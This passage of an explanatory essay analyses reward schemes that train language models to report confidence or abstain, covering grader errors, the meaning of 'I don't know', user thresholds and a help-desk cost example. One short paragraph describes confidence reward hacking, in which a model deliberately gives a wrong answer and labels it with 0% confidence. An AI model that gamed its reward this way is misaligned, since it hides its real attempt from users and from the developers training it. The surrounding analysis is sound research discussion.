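Terven and colleagues acknowledge that a grader that matches text can reject a valid answer. Accepting a false answer is worse for honesty. Suppose a popular answer has only a 30% chance of being true, and the grader accepts half of such answers when they are false. The chance that the grader accepts it is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. An ideal model reports 65% confidence and prefers this answer to a less popular one that has a 60% chance of being true and that the grader would always mark correctly. Both the answer and the reported confidence then mislead the reader, although no other response would have earned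 more.

If *m* and *n* are the same for every question, a developer can measure them and convert the reports back into chances of being true. But *m* and *n* usually differ between questions, so a single correction can't work for every report.

Grading errors do more damage to a three-outcome reward with a high threshold. Suppose the grader rejects one true answer in ten and makes no other mistakes, so *p* is never above 0.9. At a threshold of 0.9, an ideal model has nothing to gain from answering any question, even when it is certain. A model that reported its confidence would write "90%" beside an answer it was certain about, and a developer who knew the rejection rate could divide by 0.9 to recover 100%.

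### "I don't know" as a statement

With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, an ideal model maximizes its expected reward by responding "I don't know" when its probability *p* of being correct is 0.49 and answering without qualification when *p* is 0.51. Whether these responses are honest depends on what a reader takes them to mean.

Zong and colleagues give the example of asking a friend how long you have to file a claim after an accident and being told "a year". Whether the friend did anything wrong depends on who they are, what they based the answer on, and what is at stake. Zong and colleagues draw on the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that people should assert only what they know. By that standard, stating an answer as fact at *p* = 0.51, when it is barely more likely to be right than wrong, is improper even if the answer happens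 to be true.

"I don't know" is literally true at *p* = 0.49, but it would be just as true at 0.51. A model that says this isn't lying, but it is withholding a best guess that is right almost half the time. This can still mislead, since a reader could easily conclude that the model has no idea.

Announcing the threshold changes what an answer and an abstention mean. If the user has written "answer only if you are more than 50% sure", an answer means "I am more than 50% sure" and an abstention means "I am not". A model that answers at 51% confidence and abstains at 49% is therefore truthful both times. If the instruction is to guess whenever unsure, an answer means only "this is my best guess", as on an exam with no penalty for errors. When nobody states a threshold, the reader has to assume one. Kalai and colleagues note that even OpenAI specifies only a ranking, with a correct answer above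 no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is consistent with any threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

However, this shared understanding depends on the reader knowing the threshold. If the user forwards the answer without the instruction, the next reader sees a flat assertion again. The same problem arises if training fixed a threshold that users never see. Readers can understand "I'm 51% sure it's a year" without knowing any threshold. When the model abstains at a stated threshold of 0.9, "I'm not sure enough to meet your standard" would be clearer than "I don't know", since the model might be 85% sure.

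A response can state its confidence accurately and still be dishonest. In confidence reward hacking, the model accurately states 0% confidence in its answer, but it presents a deliberate error as its attempt.

### Two users with different needs

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask the three questions from the running example. For Ana, a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, so she needs to be more than 50% certain before she acts. Ben needs more than 90% certainty because an error does him nine times as much harm. The table shows the expected total for each if they act on every answer the scheme gives them reason to trust. Where a scheme provides no number, they act on every answer given.

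| What the model does | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| States *p* for every answer | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Answers above a fixed 0.5 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| Answers above a fixed 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Follows each user's announced threshold | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With stated probabilities, Ana acts on the answers at 0.55 and 0.95, and Ben acts only on the one at 0.95. With a cutoff fixed at 0.5, Ben receives the same two answers as Ana but can't tell which is more likely to be right. If he acts on both, he loses 3 points on average. If he knows the cutoff, his best choice is to ignore the model, which earns 0 and gives up the gain from the 0.95 answer. A cutoff of 0.9 suits Ben, but Ana loses the small gain from the 0.55 answer.

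The first row assumes that *q* equals *p*, which trained models achieve only roughly and mostly on familiar material. If the model writes "92%" for the second question, Ben acts on it and loses 3.5 points on average. Still, users or developers with some marked answers can correct numbers that tend to be too high, as long as the model gives numbers at all. The last row assumes that the model reliably follows announced thresholds, which most of the trained models failed to do.

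### Where three outcomes are enough

Many systems have only one kind of user. Suppose a company's help desk saves $5 when a model answers a question correctly, loses $45 when it answers wrongly, and passes abstentions to its staff at the usual cost. Then λ = 9, and the company only needs to know whether *p* is above 0.9. A proper score would use part of its incentive to separate 20% from 40%, which makes no difference to the company's decisions. Under the three-outcome reward, the model can also follow the best policy without a graded credence. Kumaran's two clusters suggest that some models already have a roughly two-valued internal signal.

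Grading is also simpler because nobody has to mark answers the model withholds, which saves significant effort when marking requires an expert.

Three-outcome rewards protect against deliberate errors, but so does a reward of correctness minus the Brier penalty. This protection is therefore an advantage only over badly designed confidence rewards.

Readers who dislike percentages may prefer a plain answer or "I don't know". A developer can offer them that without a three-outcome reward by training the model to report a probability and applying the cutoff afterwards, as Che and colleagues propose. If the help desk's cost of an error later falls to $20, the company can lower its cutoff from 0.9 to 0.8 without retraining the model. It would have to retrain a model that had been trained at the fixed threshold.
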